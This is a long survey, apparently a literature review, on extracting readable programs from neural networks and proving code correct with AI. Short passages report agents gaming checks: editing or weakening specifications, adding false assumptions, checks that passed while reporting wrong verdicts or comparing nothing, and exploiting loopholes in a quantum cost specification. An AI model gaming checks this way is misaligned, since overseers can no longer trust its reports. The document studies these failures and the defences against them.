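Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be reduced to a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied. They think it may contain small programs for particular tasks, but leave that question to later work.

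### Programs for attention heads in language models

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) wrote programs for the attention heads of four real language models: BERT-base, GPT-2-small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B, which has about three billion weights. The four models have 1,664 attention heads in total. They did not try to extract a whole model.

For each token, a head assigns weights to the tokens it can draw on, and the weights add up to 1. A weight of 0.8 on a token means that the head takes 80% of its information from there. The procedure for one head is:

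1. Record the head's weights on a set of simple children's stories.
2. Give a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, a summary of the strongest weights, and ask for a Python function that predicts them from the text alone.
3. Score the function, show the language model where its predictions were best and worst, and let it revise the code once.

The score compares the real weights *A* with the predicted weights *P*:

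similarity = Σ min(A, P) / Σ max(A, P)

If a head puts 0.8 of its weight on the first token and 0.1 on each of two others, and the program puts all its weight on the first token, their similarity is 0.8/1.2, or 67%. The library of programs cost about $150 in model calls, or around nine cents per head.

The programs written for particular heads were often poor, with an average similarity of only 28% for TinyLlama. When Hayes and colleagues compared every head with every program in the library, the average rose to 67%. For 99.9% of TinyLlama's heads and 95.8% of GPT-2's, the best program had been written for a different head. Many of the best-fitting programs put most of the weight on the first token. The method therefore seems better at sorting heads into common types than at explaining what makes each one different.

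The researchers then replaced heads in the models with the programs, starting with the heads that the programs matched best. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity on the children's stories rose by as little as 16% on average. On six multiple-choice tests of science and common sense, performance did not fall significantly until 30% to 40% of the heads had been replaced.

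Those figures are less impressive than they seem, because deleting the same heads often did little harm too. On the multiple-choice tests, GPT-2 did about as well with heads deleted as with programs in their place, until roughly half the heads were gone. The same was true of TinyLlama up to about a third. Hayes and colleagues suspect that many of the heads that are easiest to imitate do almost nothing and put their attention weight on the first token by default. Each test also used only 200 questions, which gives a random error of up to 3.5 percentage points.

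Perplexity separates the two conditions more clearly. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads with programs raised perplexity less than deleting them did, at every level tested. In TinyLlama, this was true only after about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. So some of the programs capture useful work, but the 30% to 40% figure overstates how much.

### What the attention patterns leave out

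An attention head's weights determine which tokens it draws on, what information it takes from them and how it passes that information on. The programs replace only the choice of tokens. Two heads with identical attention patterns can carry entirely different information, so a program that always picks the previous token shows where the information came from but not whether it concerned grammar, meaning or spelling.

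Attention is the smaller part of a transformer. In each layer of GPT-2, about a sixth of the weights produce the attention patterns, another sixth handle the information that heads move between positions, and the remaining two thirds belong to feed-forward networks, which process each position separately. Replacing the attention patterns of a quarter of the heads therefore replaces about 4% of the weights in the layers.

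The programs aren't entirely free of trained components either. They can call spaCy, a language-processing library whose parsers are trained on data, to find the subject of a sentence.

In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) tried to replace a language model's feed-forward networks with formulas. They compressed the data passing through a layer into fewer dimensions and used PySR to find a formula for each output. With formulas in one to seven layers, the model ran 2% to 19% faster and used up to 18.7% less memory, but its predictions got worse. Compression alone made them almost as bad, so most of the loss apparently comes from the detail that compression discards rather than from the formulas.

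That is encouraging for speed, which was the purpose. But the formulas, though short, are not much easier to interpret than the weights, because each input mixes many internal quantities and nobody can say what the mixture represents.

### Faithful programs and correct programs

Three of the four extraction methods turn a whole network into code, but only tiny networks, while the fourth works on language models and turns only a small part of the model into code.

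| | MIPS | Discrete Transformer | Decompiling to RASP | Attention-head programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Recurrent, with 1 to 81 numbers in its hidden state | Transformer, mostly one or two layers | Transformer, one to four layers | Language models of up to about 3 billion weights |
| Special training | Search for the smallest network that works | New design, trained from scratch | None | None |
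| Part turned into code | All | All | All | Attention patterns of some heads |
| Best evidence of a match | All test answers correct on 32 of 62 tasks | All test answers correct on 20 of 24 tasks | Same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs | Perplexity up 16% with a quarter of heads replaced |
| Readability | Short, sometimes with strange constants | Short after rounding and simplifying | Often a few lines, sometimes with tables of numbers | Ordinary Python inside an opaque model |

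The evidence in the fourth row covers both faithfulness, which means that a program behaves as the network does, mistakes included, and correctness, which means that it does the task. MIPS tests its programs against the right answers, while Huang and colleagues test theirs against the network. The two tests agree when the network makes no mistakes, as was the case in the MIPS benchmark.

When a network is imperfect, a program that copies it less faithfully can work better. Tan and colleagues trained a network on a single path of the Lorenz system, a set of equations known for chaotic behaviour, and then replaced the network's central part with formulas. The original network predicted the training path better, but the version with formulas had much lower errors over 200 new paths, probably because the network had learned quirks of the one path it was trained on.

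Extraction can also reveal that a network never learned the rule people hoped to find in it. Tan and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues of transformers trained on planetary orbits. The transformers predicted the orbits accurately, but the formulas fitted to their predictions differed from Newton's law of gravitation and varied between samples of data. Code extracted from such a network would be a collection of rules that each work only in some cases, so it would be better to write a program for planetary motion from textbook physics.

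Faithfulness matters most to people who plan to keep using the network and want to know what it does. If the goal is to replace the network with code, extraction has to be weighed against every other way of getting a correct program.

### When extraction beats writing the program afresh

The best case for extracting formulas from a trained network instead of directly from data comes from physics. Suppose the data record how 100 particles move, and the goal is a formula for the force between two of them. Each particle's acceleration depends on all the others, so a direct search has to find the force formula and the formula that combines the forces at the same time. If there are 1,000 candidates for each, the search covers a million pairs. Tan and colleagues trained a network with one part for the force between two particles and another for the combination. They could then fit a formula to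 each part separately, which leaves only 2,000 candidates. They recovered the correct force law in all four of their simulated systems, while fitting formulas directly to the raw data failed.

Those laws were already known, but Tan and colleagues also cite 2020 work in which Cranmer and others used the same approach to find a new formula for the density of dark matter that outperformed the ones people had designed. This is stronger evidence for extraction than anything in the algorithmic benchmarks, because no language model could have memorized the answer.

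In these examples, however, people had already built the right structure into the network by assuming that forces act between pairs and add up. Also, the alternative was a search for formulas, not a language model. A coding agent given the same data might split the problem the same way.

For most other tasks, extraction succeeds when the network has learned something that fits in a short program, which is the kind of program language models write most easily. Adding binary numbers, sorting a list and checking brackets all have textbook solutions, which a language model can write in seconds without anyone training a network and analysing its weights. Extraction would be most valuable for abilities that nobody knows how to program, but networks with those abilities are much larger than any that these methods have fully turned into code.

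A fair test would compare a coding agent with an extraction method on tasks that have no published algorithm. Both would have all the training data, run their own code, and query the trained network without limit, but only the extraction method would have the weights. If it found better programs, the weights would have supplied information that the network's behaviour does not. Of the work covered here, the MIPS benchmark comes closest to this test, but it gave the language model only one example.

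## Vision, language and stored knowledge: can they be written as programs?

Most of the networks that researchers have fully turned into code did tasks with textbook solutions. Nobody has such a solution for recognising a dog in a photograph or answering an open question in plain English, but Tegmark and Omohundro expect that networks for these tasks can also be turned into code without losing performance. Their proposal depends on finding a program that people can read and prove things about, because copying a network's arithmetic into code leaves it as opaque as before.

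A counting argument shows that a shorter program need not exist. There are 2^n strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2^(n−19) programs that are at least 20 bits shorter. So fewer than one string in 500,000 can be produced by a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string. If a network's weights were a typical string, no program much shorter than the weights could reproduce them. Trained weights aren't typical, because training fits them to regularities in the data, so the argument can't determine whether a particular network has a shorter program. No general method can compute the length of the shortest program for a given output. Researchers can, however, measure how much information a network holds, which sets a minimum size for any replacement, and try to write the replacement.

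### How many bits a language model stores

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge language models store by using facts about invented people. Each fact was chosen at random, so they knew exactly how much information it contained. Specifying one of 67,200 possible birth dates takes log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits. Birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun took another 32 bits. The researchers trained models on short biographies of up to 20 million such people, then calculated how many bits a model must hold to recall the facts as accurately as it did.

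After training on each fact about 1,000 times, the models held about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter across a wide range of sizes and designs. With 100 exposures, they held 1 bit per parameter. At the higher rate, a model with 100 million parameters can hold the details of roughly four million people.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. They calculated how many bits it would take to write down the strings with the trained model's help, and counted the saving as stored information. As they added more strings, the saving levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a much lower figure from a similar experiment with random labels, so the constant depends heavily on the set-up:

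| Material | Bits per parameter | Information in 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.8 | 0.8 gigabytes |
| Invented biographies, 100 exposures | 1 | 1 gigabyte |
| Invented biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 2 gigabytes |
| Random strings | 3.6 | 3.6 gigabytes |

Eight billion parameters that store 2 bits each hold 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. Any program that recalls the same facts must also take up about 2 gigabytes. For example, if each of a million invented people has one of 67,200 possible birth dates, there are 67,200^1,000,000 possible combinations. Each combination needs its own program, and there are only enough short programs for a tiny fraction of them, so almost all need a program of about 16 million bits or more.

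The program could still be smaller than the network, because eight billion weights at the usual 16 bits each take up 16 gigabytes, eight times as much as the facts. A real model may also hold far fewer useful facts than its capacity allows. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, and the model saw each useful fact 100 times, its capacity for those facts fell by a factor of 20. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorise until they are full, then start to replace memorised details with general patterns. The 2 gigabytes is therefore an estimate of such a model's capacity, and no one has measured how much a commercial model stores.

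A program with a language model's breadth of knowledge can't be short. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a network would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database. But a long program can still be readable, just as anyone can look up a number in a long telephone directory or correct a wrong one.

### Moving the facts into a database

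As described earlier, Tegmark suggests handling the problem of size by storing facts in a database and keeping the procedures that use them small. A proof could then show, without examining each entry, that the lookup always returns the stored entry, but it couldn't show that the entry is true.

Ok and Lee (2026) come close to testing this in *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*. They had three leading language models build systems that answer four-option science questions. The models could not train anything and saw only ten sample questions. When free to choose a design, all three wrote facts as plain sentences and a fixed procedure for looking them up.

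The first version by Claude Opus 5.5 has 4,288 facts and a dictionary that groups 361,150 words into 3,368 concepts, so that "bird" and "birds" count as the same thing. Let *q* be the concepts in the question, *o* the concepts that appear only in a particular option, and *k* the concepts in a stored fact. The main part of the option's score is

score = the largest value of (k·q)(k·o) over all the facts

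where each product measures how far two sets of concepts overlap. Because the two overlaps are multiplied, a fact counts only if it connects the question to the option. One test question asks which adaptation helps a bird fly. A stored fact about hollow bones making birds light gives "hollow bones" a support of 70, while the best facts for the three wrong options give them only 13 to 22.

This system is easy to inspect and repair. Deleting one fact changed fewer than one of the 3,530 test answers on average. Its accuracy is another matter:

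| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Best small network trained only on science questions | 32.7% |
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 39.2% |
| Written facts and lookup, fifth version | 54.4% |
| UltraBERT, 190 million parameters | 63.8% |
| Qwen3.5, 752 million parameters | 82.1% |

The last two networks and Gemma 3 had learned from large amounts of text before the researchers trained them further on 3,358 science questions. The written facts scored higher than Gemma 3, which has 80 times as many parameters, but 28 points lower than Qwen3.5, a very small language model by current standards. The networks had far more sample questions, and a bigger collection of facts might narrow the gap. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from missing facts and how much from poor use of the facts in the collection.

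The results on the harder questions suggest that poor use of stored knowledge is part of the problem. The fifth version answered 62.6% of the easy questions correctly and 37.8% of the hard ones. Matching concepts works when one stored sentence contains concepts from both the question and the answer. It helps much less when the answer requires combining several facts, or when the question describes a familiar idea in unfamiliar words.

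There is also a lot of knowledge that is neither a fact nor a procedure in the sense Tegmark's reply requires. In "the trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big", "it" means the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase. To work this out, a reader needs to know how objects fit into containers and to notice that this knowledge is relevant. Ok and Lee's procedure is short partly because the dictionary supplies some of this knowledge by recording which words to treat as alike. A database can clearly hold birth dates and capital cities, but nobody has shown that it can hold most of what a language model has learned about using language.

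### Rudin's argument about tables of data

Readable programs are most likely to match the accuracy of opaque models on tabular data, where each row might be a borrower and each column a quantity such as age or debt. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that readable models often predict as well as opaque ones on such data, so people shouldn't assume that readability reduces accuracy.

Part of her reasoning is that noise limits the accuracy of every model. For example, whether somebody repays a loan depends partly on events missing from the data, such as a later illness. When many different models come close to the limit, there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple.

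Coding models are useful for finding the simple one. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, describe a system called CLIPPER that builds a classifier from a few short rules:

1. All training examples start with equal weight.
2. A language model sees a sample of up to 100 examples and writes one rule, such as a test that picks out people likely to have a high income.
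3. CLIPPER adds up the weight of the positive examples that the rule covers, *p*, and of the negative ones, *q*. The rule's vote is ½ ln(p/q), apart from a small correction that avoids dividing by zero.
4. Positive examples that the rule covers lose weight and negative ones gain it, so the next rule concentrates on what the earlier rules got wrong.

A rule that covers 20% of the weight in positive examples and 5% in negative ones gets a vote of ½ ln 4, or about 0.69. The program can then classify new cases without the language model by adding the votes of all matching rules to a fixed starting value and checking whether the total is positive.

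With 1,200 training examples, CLIPPER's average error over seven tables was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for SLIPPER, a classical rule learner given samples of the same size. The typical classifier had between 5 and 14 rules. When the researchers replaced the names of columns and categories with meaningless labels, errors tended to rise, so the language model's background knowledge was helping. Because these comparisons are with other readable methods, they show that language models can write good readable classifiers, but not how these compare with the best opaque ones.

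*Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) compares a readable model with an opaque one. In the readable model, a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes ten yes-or-no questions about each case and answers them, and a simple formula adds up the answers with fixed weights. In the opaque model, the same language model classifies each case directly.

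| Task | Ten questions and a formula | Language model directly |
|---|---|---|
| Credit risk, two classes | 69.0% | 50.7% |
| Emotions in online comments, seven classes | 41.0% | 38.7% |
| News topics, four classes | 81.3% | 89.7% |

The credit result is only weak support for Rudin's argument, because the language model used for comparison had no training examples and called about four in five borrowers risky. A fair test would use an opaque model trained on the same data. The difference on emotions could easily be chance, since each test set had only 100 cases. On news topics, the readable version scored eight points lower. In all three tasks, the readable version also still depends on a neural network, because a language model has to answer its ten questions, one of which might be whether an article contains sports terminology.

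Rudin makes her claim for data whose columns already have a meaning, such as a debt or a diagnosis that someone measured or recorded before the program starts. Text is an intermediate case. CLIPPER's rules work well on spam because certain words and character patterns often indicate it, but a reader often needs the whole sentence to tell whether a remark is sarcastic.

A single pixel means almost nothing by itself. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and moving a dog slightly to the left in it changes thousands of them without changing the correct label. The argument about noise is also weaker for images. People agree on how to label most photographs of dogs, so noise doesn't limit every model to the same modest accuracy, and a simple model can be much less accurate than the best one.

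### Recognising images without a network

Weng's coding agent wrote one program that found the ball in Breakout by its colour and another that played a first-person shooter from the screen image without a trained network. But games draw their objects from a small set of images. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng writes that he can't imagine an agent solving ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs to classify, in pure Python without a network.

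In a controlled comparison, *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had four coding agents write programs that mark which parts of a medical scan belong to, say, a heart chamber or a tumour. The programs are scored by Dice, which is twice the area shared by the program's marking and the true region, divided by the sum of their areas. If the marking and the true region each cover 100 pixels and share 80, the score is 0.8.

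In one condition the agents had four hours and could use only classical methods, without neural networks, and in another they had eight hours and could train networks from scratch. The baseline was nnU-Net, a specialist system that trains a network for each task. It ran on a graphics chip, while the agents had only ordinary processors. The agents' columns below show their best program for each task, which slightly overstates their performance.

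| Task | Agents, classical methods | Agents, own networks | nnU-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart ultrasound (FeEcho4D) | 0.749 | 0.757 | 0.719 |
| Heart ultrasound (CAMUS) | 0.876 | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Blood vessels in X-rays (CARDIAG) | 0.812 | 0.850 | 0.876 |
| Separate segments of arteries (ARCADE) | 0.190 | 0.354 | 0.356 |
| Masses in the heart (CardioMassTTE) | 0.483 | 0.766 | 0.804 |
| Average of nine flat-image tasks | 0.494 | 0.602 | 0.605 |
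| Average of four 3D tasks | 0.685 | 0.664 | 0.779 |

The agents almost matched nnU-Net on 2D images, but only with programs that train neural networks. Their classical programs, which use no neural networks, reached 82% of nnU-Net's score on 2D images and 88% on 3D scans. Allowing networks improved the result in all 22 matched comparisons on 2D images. On 3D scans, the classical programs beat the agents' own networks, probably because eight hours on a CPU is too little time to train them. The 3D version of nnU-Net typically took 27 hours to train on a GPU.

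How much performance drops without neural networks varies greatly by task. The classical program beat nnU-Net on the first ultrasound task and came close on blood vessels, but it did badly at finding masses and at telling one segment of an artery from another. A plausible reason is that vessels stand out by their brightness and shape, while a mass can look much like the tissue around it and a segment's name depends on its place in the vessel tree.

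Some of the gap may be due to the shorter time limit. But the classical scores may also overstate what readable code can do, because a rule against networks still permits opaque statistical models, such as the kernel-regression controller for a running robot. Scans are also easier than photographs in one respect, because the program can be written for a known organ in a roughly known position.

None of this contradicts the literal claim that networks lose their advantage once somebody has discovered a good algorithm. For heart chambers in ultrasound images, a coding agent can apparently find one in an afternoon. For photographs, an algorithm much simpler than a trained network may not exist, and coding agents haven't produced one, so the claim of no performance loss is about programs that nobody has.

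### Leaving perception to a network

One compromise is to write the rules as code and keep a network for perception. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2026) describes programs that call a vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text, to identify what is in a picture. The programs then combine the answers using ordinary logic. Even small models did better inside such programs than when they answered directly, especially on tasks that need complex reasoning. Weng suggests a similar division for robots, with small networks for perception and code for the rules, tests and safety limits.

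This puts the part that people can check into code, but any proof about the whole system depends on the network's output. For example, one could prove that a car brakes whenever its network detects a pedestrian, but the proof wouldn't cover pedestrians the network misses.

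## Proving that the code is correct

A program found by search or extracted from a network's weights comes with test scores. Guaranteeing that it is correct also requires a specification and a machine-checked proof that the program meets it for every input. Tegmark and Omohundro propose that people write the specification and AI produces the code and the proof. The guarantee is only as good as the specification, and it is easy to write one that is too weak, even for sorting a list.

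### A specification for sorting

For every input list *x*, the output list *y* must satisfy two conditions:

```
ordered:      y[i] ≤ y[i+1] for every position i except the last
permutation:  every value occurs as often in y as in x
```

Together they leave only one possible output, because two ordered lists with the same items are identical. Loosen either condition and useless programs get through:

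| Specification | A program that meets it |
|---|---|
| Ordered | Always returns an empty list |
| Ordered, same length as the input | Returns a list of zeros |
| Permutation | Returns the input unchanged |
| Ordered, same values as the input, ignoring repeats | Turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 |

Each of these programs has a valid proof. The last one is the most dangerous because it works on every list without repeats, so it might also pass a careless set of tests.

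A proof for a real sorting program looks much like the one for binary addition. Suppose the program inserts the items one at a time into their places in the output. After *k* items, the output is ordered and is a permutation of the first *k* inputs. This is true at the start, when both are empty, and inserting each item just before the first larger one keeps it true, so it is true at the end. *WybeCoder* (2026), a system in which language models write code and prove it correct in Lean, handled programs as complex as Heapsort, which is faster than this method but harder to verify.

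Even the full specification leaves out speed. A program that tried every arrangement of the list until it found an ordered one would be provably correct, but for 20 items it may have to try 2.4 × 10^18 arrangements. Competitive code needs a separate speed test or a second theorem about its running time.

### How often AI could write the proof in 2025

Bursuc and colleagues built the largest benchmark of AI on this task, which they call vericoding. It has 12,504 specifications, about half of them new or newly translated. The language model receives a specification and fills in blanks for the code and the proof. A checker runs the result and returns any errors, and the model gets five attempts (ten on the hardest group).

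The specifications are written in Dafny, Lean or Verus, which verifies Rust programs. Dafny and Verus pass most of the logic to an automatic solver, so the model mainly has to supply hints such as loop invariants. In Lean, the model has to choose the steps of the proof.

| Language | Specifications | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
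| Verus | 2,334 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The percentages cover only tasks that passed quality checks, and the Lean figures also leave out about 4,000 tasks with weaker specifications. People usually quote the figures in the last column, but achieving those success rates requires running all nine models.

The same caution applies to the progress Tegmark cites on the easier task of proving existing Dafny code correct, from 68% to 96% in about a year. The 68% is one model's score, while the 96% is the share of problems solved by at least one of several models. The best single model reached 89%, which is still a large improvement.

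The models wrote plausible code easily but mostly failed at the proofs. They did badly on 62 tasks about arithmetic with very long numbers, including binary addition. At least one model solved 48.4% of these in Dafny, but only 12.9% in Lean and 4.8% in Verus.

Bursuc and colleagues also read a sample of the successful answers. In about 9%, the specifications were too weak, and in another 15% they had lost part of their meaning when translated between languages. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the model had proved something other than what the task's writer intended.

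### Results from 2026

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) comes closest to a rerun. It gave 423 of the Lean tasks to ten newer models with their extended reasoning switched off. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 24.6%, and the American commercial models scored only 0.7 to 4.0 percentage points higher than their predecessors. These results are weak evidence about the best systems, which reason at length and run the checker as they work.

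Coding agents do far better, at least when most of the project already exists. VeriSoftBench has 500 proof tasks from existing Lean projects. On a subset of 100, agents without special tools solved between 93 and 100, according to *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026). VeruSAGE-Bench has 849 proof tasks from eight verified Rust systems. According to *SeVerus* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 has reportedly solved 93.9% of them, at an average cost of $13.65 each.

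These benchmarks overstate the agents' ability, because somebody has already written the rest of the proof around each gap. *SeVerus* tested this by removing the surrounding proof material. Success fell and costs rose for all three models.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) asks agents to write both the code and the proofs for 43 whole projects, which contain 743 functions and 2,705 specifications in total. A project counts as solved only if the agent proves every specification. The best agent solved 27 projects, and ten were not solved by any agent.

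Their bank ledger example shows why they insist on every specification. One specification requires that if an account doesn't exist yet, creating it gives it a balance of zero. On its own, that would allow a program that wipes out everyone else's balance whenever a new customer joins.

The agents in this test often replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to verify. That is a sensible way to get a proof, but the simpler program can be slower and still meet a specification that covers only correct outputs. On the harder projects, the agents tended to prove each statement separately instead of building a library of shared results, and their rewrites sometimes broke proofs elsewhere in the project.

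Proofs about the designs of real systems also remain difficult. In *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), an agent has to prove a claim about a design or find a counterexample, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded on 44.3% of the claims within three attempts.

In all of these tests, the agent receives the specification. *SWE-Proof* (2026) adds formal specifications to the 500 everyday programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, starting from solutions already known to be correct. Its evaluation identifies writing the specification as the main unsolved problem. Proof-writing has improved quickly, so the difficulty seems to be moving to writing specifications, which Tegmark and Omohundro want to leave to people.

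### Keeping the agent away from the checker

An agent that can edit the specification can always succeed by replacing it with one that is trivially true. It can also add a false assumption, from which anything can be proved. Bursuc et al. and Ye et al. therefore lock the specification and reject such assumptions.

A locked specification protects only the part of the system that it covers. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes Claude agents that wrote more than 87,000 lines of Rust for programs that check the answers of other software. One checker had passed verification, but the code that reported its result could print the wrong verdict. Another agent's comparison test always passed because it had the wrong file names and compared nothing. In each serious case, the agent's own checks had passed, and independent review or testing found the fault.

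### Quantum algorithms with proofs

In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI used proofs in a search for quantum programs that need fewer resources. Agents based on Gemini 4 carried out the search. A quantum computer works on qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. Today's quantum computers are too small to run most of these programs, and ordinary computers can't simulate them, so a search can't score the candidates by running them.

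For each problem, the researchers wrote a specification in Lean with blanks for the program, its claimed cost, a proof that it works and a proof of the cost. A separate verifier checked every submission against a locked copy of the specification, so teams of agents could reuse one another's results without anyone reading the code.

For most of the problems, the measure of resource use is the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, a type of operation that needs a lot of resources on machines that correct their own errors.

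| Task | Cost of the baseline | Cost of the new program | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine, a routine for loading data | Over 1.08 × 10^8 | 3.70 × 10^5 | Over 290 times |
| How fusion fuel slows a particle | 5.42 × 10^15 | 4.59 × 10^14 | 11.8 times |
| A light-sensitive molecule | 4.98 × 10^15 | 6.06 × 10^14 | 8.2 times |
| An enzyme that breaks down medicines | 1.09 × 10^12 | 4.37 × 10^11 | 2.5 times |

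On a fifth problem, searching a list with several queries at once, the new programs needed up to 2.57 times fewer rounds.

The fusion result came from using a physical limit on how many electrons can occupy one place. The simulation repeats a basic step, and the number of repetitions depends on the strongest interaction the program has to allow for. The older program allowed for impossible arrangements in which many electrons crowd into one place. The agents' program moves the electrons onto a grid in ordinary space, where the laws of physics permit at most two at any point. This cut the number of steps by a factor of 12.8 but made each step take 1.42 times as much computation, so the total computation was reduced by a factor of about 9. The rest of the improvement comes from using 4,338 qubits instead of 5,650.

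Lean proved that each new program does what its specification requires, within a stated error, and uses no more resources than claimed. It didn't prove the reductions in resource use, because those also depend on the baselines, which the researchers calculated from published work. The baselines vary in strength. For the enzyme, the researchers roughly halved the published figure before comparing, to account for recent improvements. Without that adjustment, the reduction would have been about 5 times. The arcsine baseline comes from a 2018 paper and is also less accurate than the new program.

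Most of the arcsine gain also came without proofs. The agents first restricted themselves to a type of circuit that an ordinary computer can test in seconds, which cut the cost by a factor of about 260, to 4.15 × 10^5. They then lifted the restriction and relied on proofs, which reduced the cost by another 11%. Testing was impossible for the three simulations, so the proofs were essential there.

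The agents also found loopholes in the specification. For example, in some candidates they exploited the way it counted one type of gate, without improving the circuit. The proofs were valid, so the researchers had to correct the specification.

Exame's *IA do Google reduz em até 290 vezes recursos exigidos por cálculo* (2026) points out that the team hasn't shown performance on quantum hardware. Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) adds that the figures are the company's own and that its announcement mentions no independent evaluation. Not having one mentioned matters less here than it did for AlphaEvolve's commercial results, because the specifications and proofs are public and anyone can rerun the checker. Outsiders still have to judge the baselines and whether the specifications describe the right problem.

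This is strong evidence that AI can write better code and prove it correct when experts supply an exact specification. But the baselines were human-designed algorithms, so the work doesn't turn a trained network's ability into code.

### From a network to a proof

Tegmark's demonstration with binary addition goes all the way from a trained network to Python code extracted from it and a Dafny proof that the code is correct. In the talk he said that the proof covers "any numbers whatsoever", but the proof that Michaud and colleagues published covers only inputs of up to ten digits.

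The proof concerns only the extracted program, so it would hold even if the network had made mistakes. But it requires a definition of the right answer that doesn't refer to the network. Such a definition takes one line for addition, but nobody has one for translation or face recognition.

Larger projects cover only part of the path from network to code to proof. The other extraction methods described earlier turn a network into code, but only test results support that code's correctness. Tegmark said in 2025 that his group was verifying the messaging app Signal, which is far bigger than an adder but was written by people. The quantum programs come with proofs, but they start from a specification instead of a network.

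### Why a readable game policy isn't a proved one

The programs that coding agents wrote for games seem like promising candidates for proof because they consist of short rules that a person can follow. The Breakout program reached the maximum score in all three of its test games, but that doesn't show that it always will, and there are too many cases to check them all. The console's memory alone has 128 bytes, or 1,024 bits, which gives 2^1024 possible states, compared with 13 orderings for a three-number sort.

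A proof would need a formal model of how the ball moves and bounces, and then an invariant. Suppose the ball will land in *t* steps at a horizontal distance *d* from the centre of the paddle, which moves *v* pixels per step and extends *w* pixels on each side. The paddle can reach the ball only if

d ≤ v·t + w

The prover would have to show that this holds after every bounce, for every angle, speed and arrangement of bricks. The program's off-centre shots and its separate rule for fast balls make the proof harder.

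Even then, the proof would show only that the paddle can always get to the ball. Proving that the program reaches the maximum score also requires showing that it does move the paddle there and that the ball eventually hits every brick. The rule for escaping repeating paths uses four shifts that happened to work in testing, and there may be a path that none of them breaks. A reader can tell from the code what the program does in each situation, but not which situations will arise.

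For other policies, the obvious theorem is false. The StarCraft program for eight marines against nine lost some of its battles, so nobody can prove that it always wins. One could try to prove its probability of winning against a particular opponent under particular rules, but the result might not hold after even a small change to the game, such as the shorter range of sight that defeated this program.

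Narrower properties are more realistic to prove. The rules of the game could serve as the specification for the programs that checked whether a language model's moves were legal. A proof of legal play would not show whether the moves were good.

### Specifying safety in the physical world

The rules of a game's world are written down as code. Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that no such code exists for the threats people worry about most. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, so a proof about the physical world can only be a proof about a model of it.

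His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that its software wouldn't fail because of certain internal bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

Biology is much harder to model. Tegmark and Omohundro want machines that make DNA to come with a proof that they can't produce anything dangerous. Dickson argues that predicting the effect of a new virus would require simulating it inside a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated. Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that the machine they received matches the one in the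 proof and has no hidden defect or back door.

One critic of Dickson's essay replies that this makes the proposal sound more ambitious than it is. Its advocates have suggested a machine that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, the software only has to compare strings, not simulate a body. That seems right, but the guarantee then covers only the sequences on the list.

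Omohundro replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He agrees with most of Dickson's specific points but not with the conclusion. He argues that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems because they can design new ones so that a proof is possible. Physicists already have laws that cover everyday phenomena, and each branch of engineering has its own formal models. His immediate goal is infrastructure that AI can't break into, meaning software without security holes, cryptography that resists attack and hardware that doesn't leak secrets. This is a narrower goal than proving that an AI will behave well.

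Another commenter accepts much of this but points out that it stops working when the requirement is that a program must not harm anything else. A proof can show that a program will never run two motors in opposite directions. But a database server somewhere on the internet might crash after a certain series of innocent requests. To rule that out, the specification would have to describe every other system the program might affect, including their undiscovered bugs. Designing one's own program carefully doesn't help with this. Omohundro also concedes that an AI hiding outside the verified infrastructure could be a huge problem.

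The results from 2026 fit both positions. Omohundro expected AI to make proofs fast and cheap, and this is happening for many software tasks. Dickson also expected AI to help with proofs, but argued that modelling and specification are the harder part, and *SWE-Proof* found this even for ordinary software. The same limit applies to the quantum programs. Lean can prove that a program correctly solves the equations for fusion fuel, but physicists have to determine whether those equations describe real fuel.

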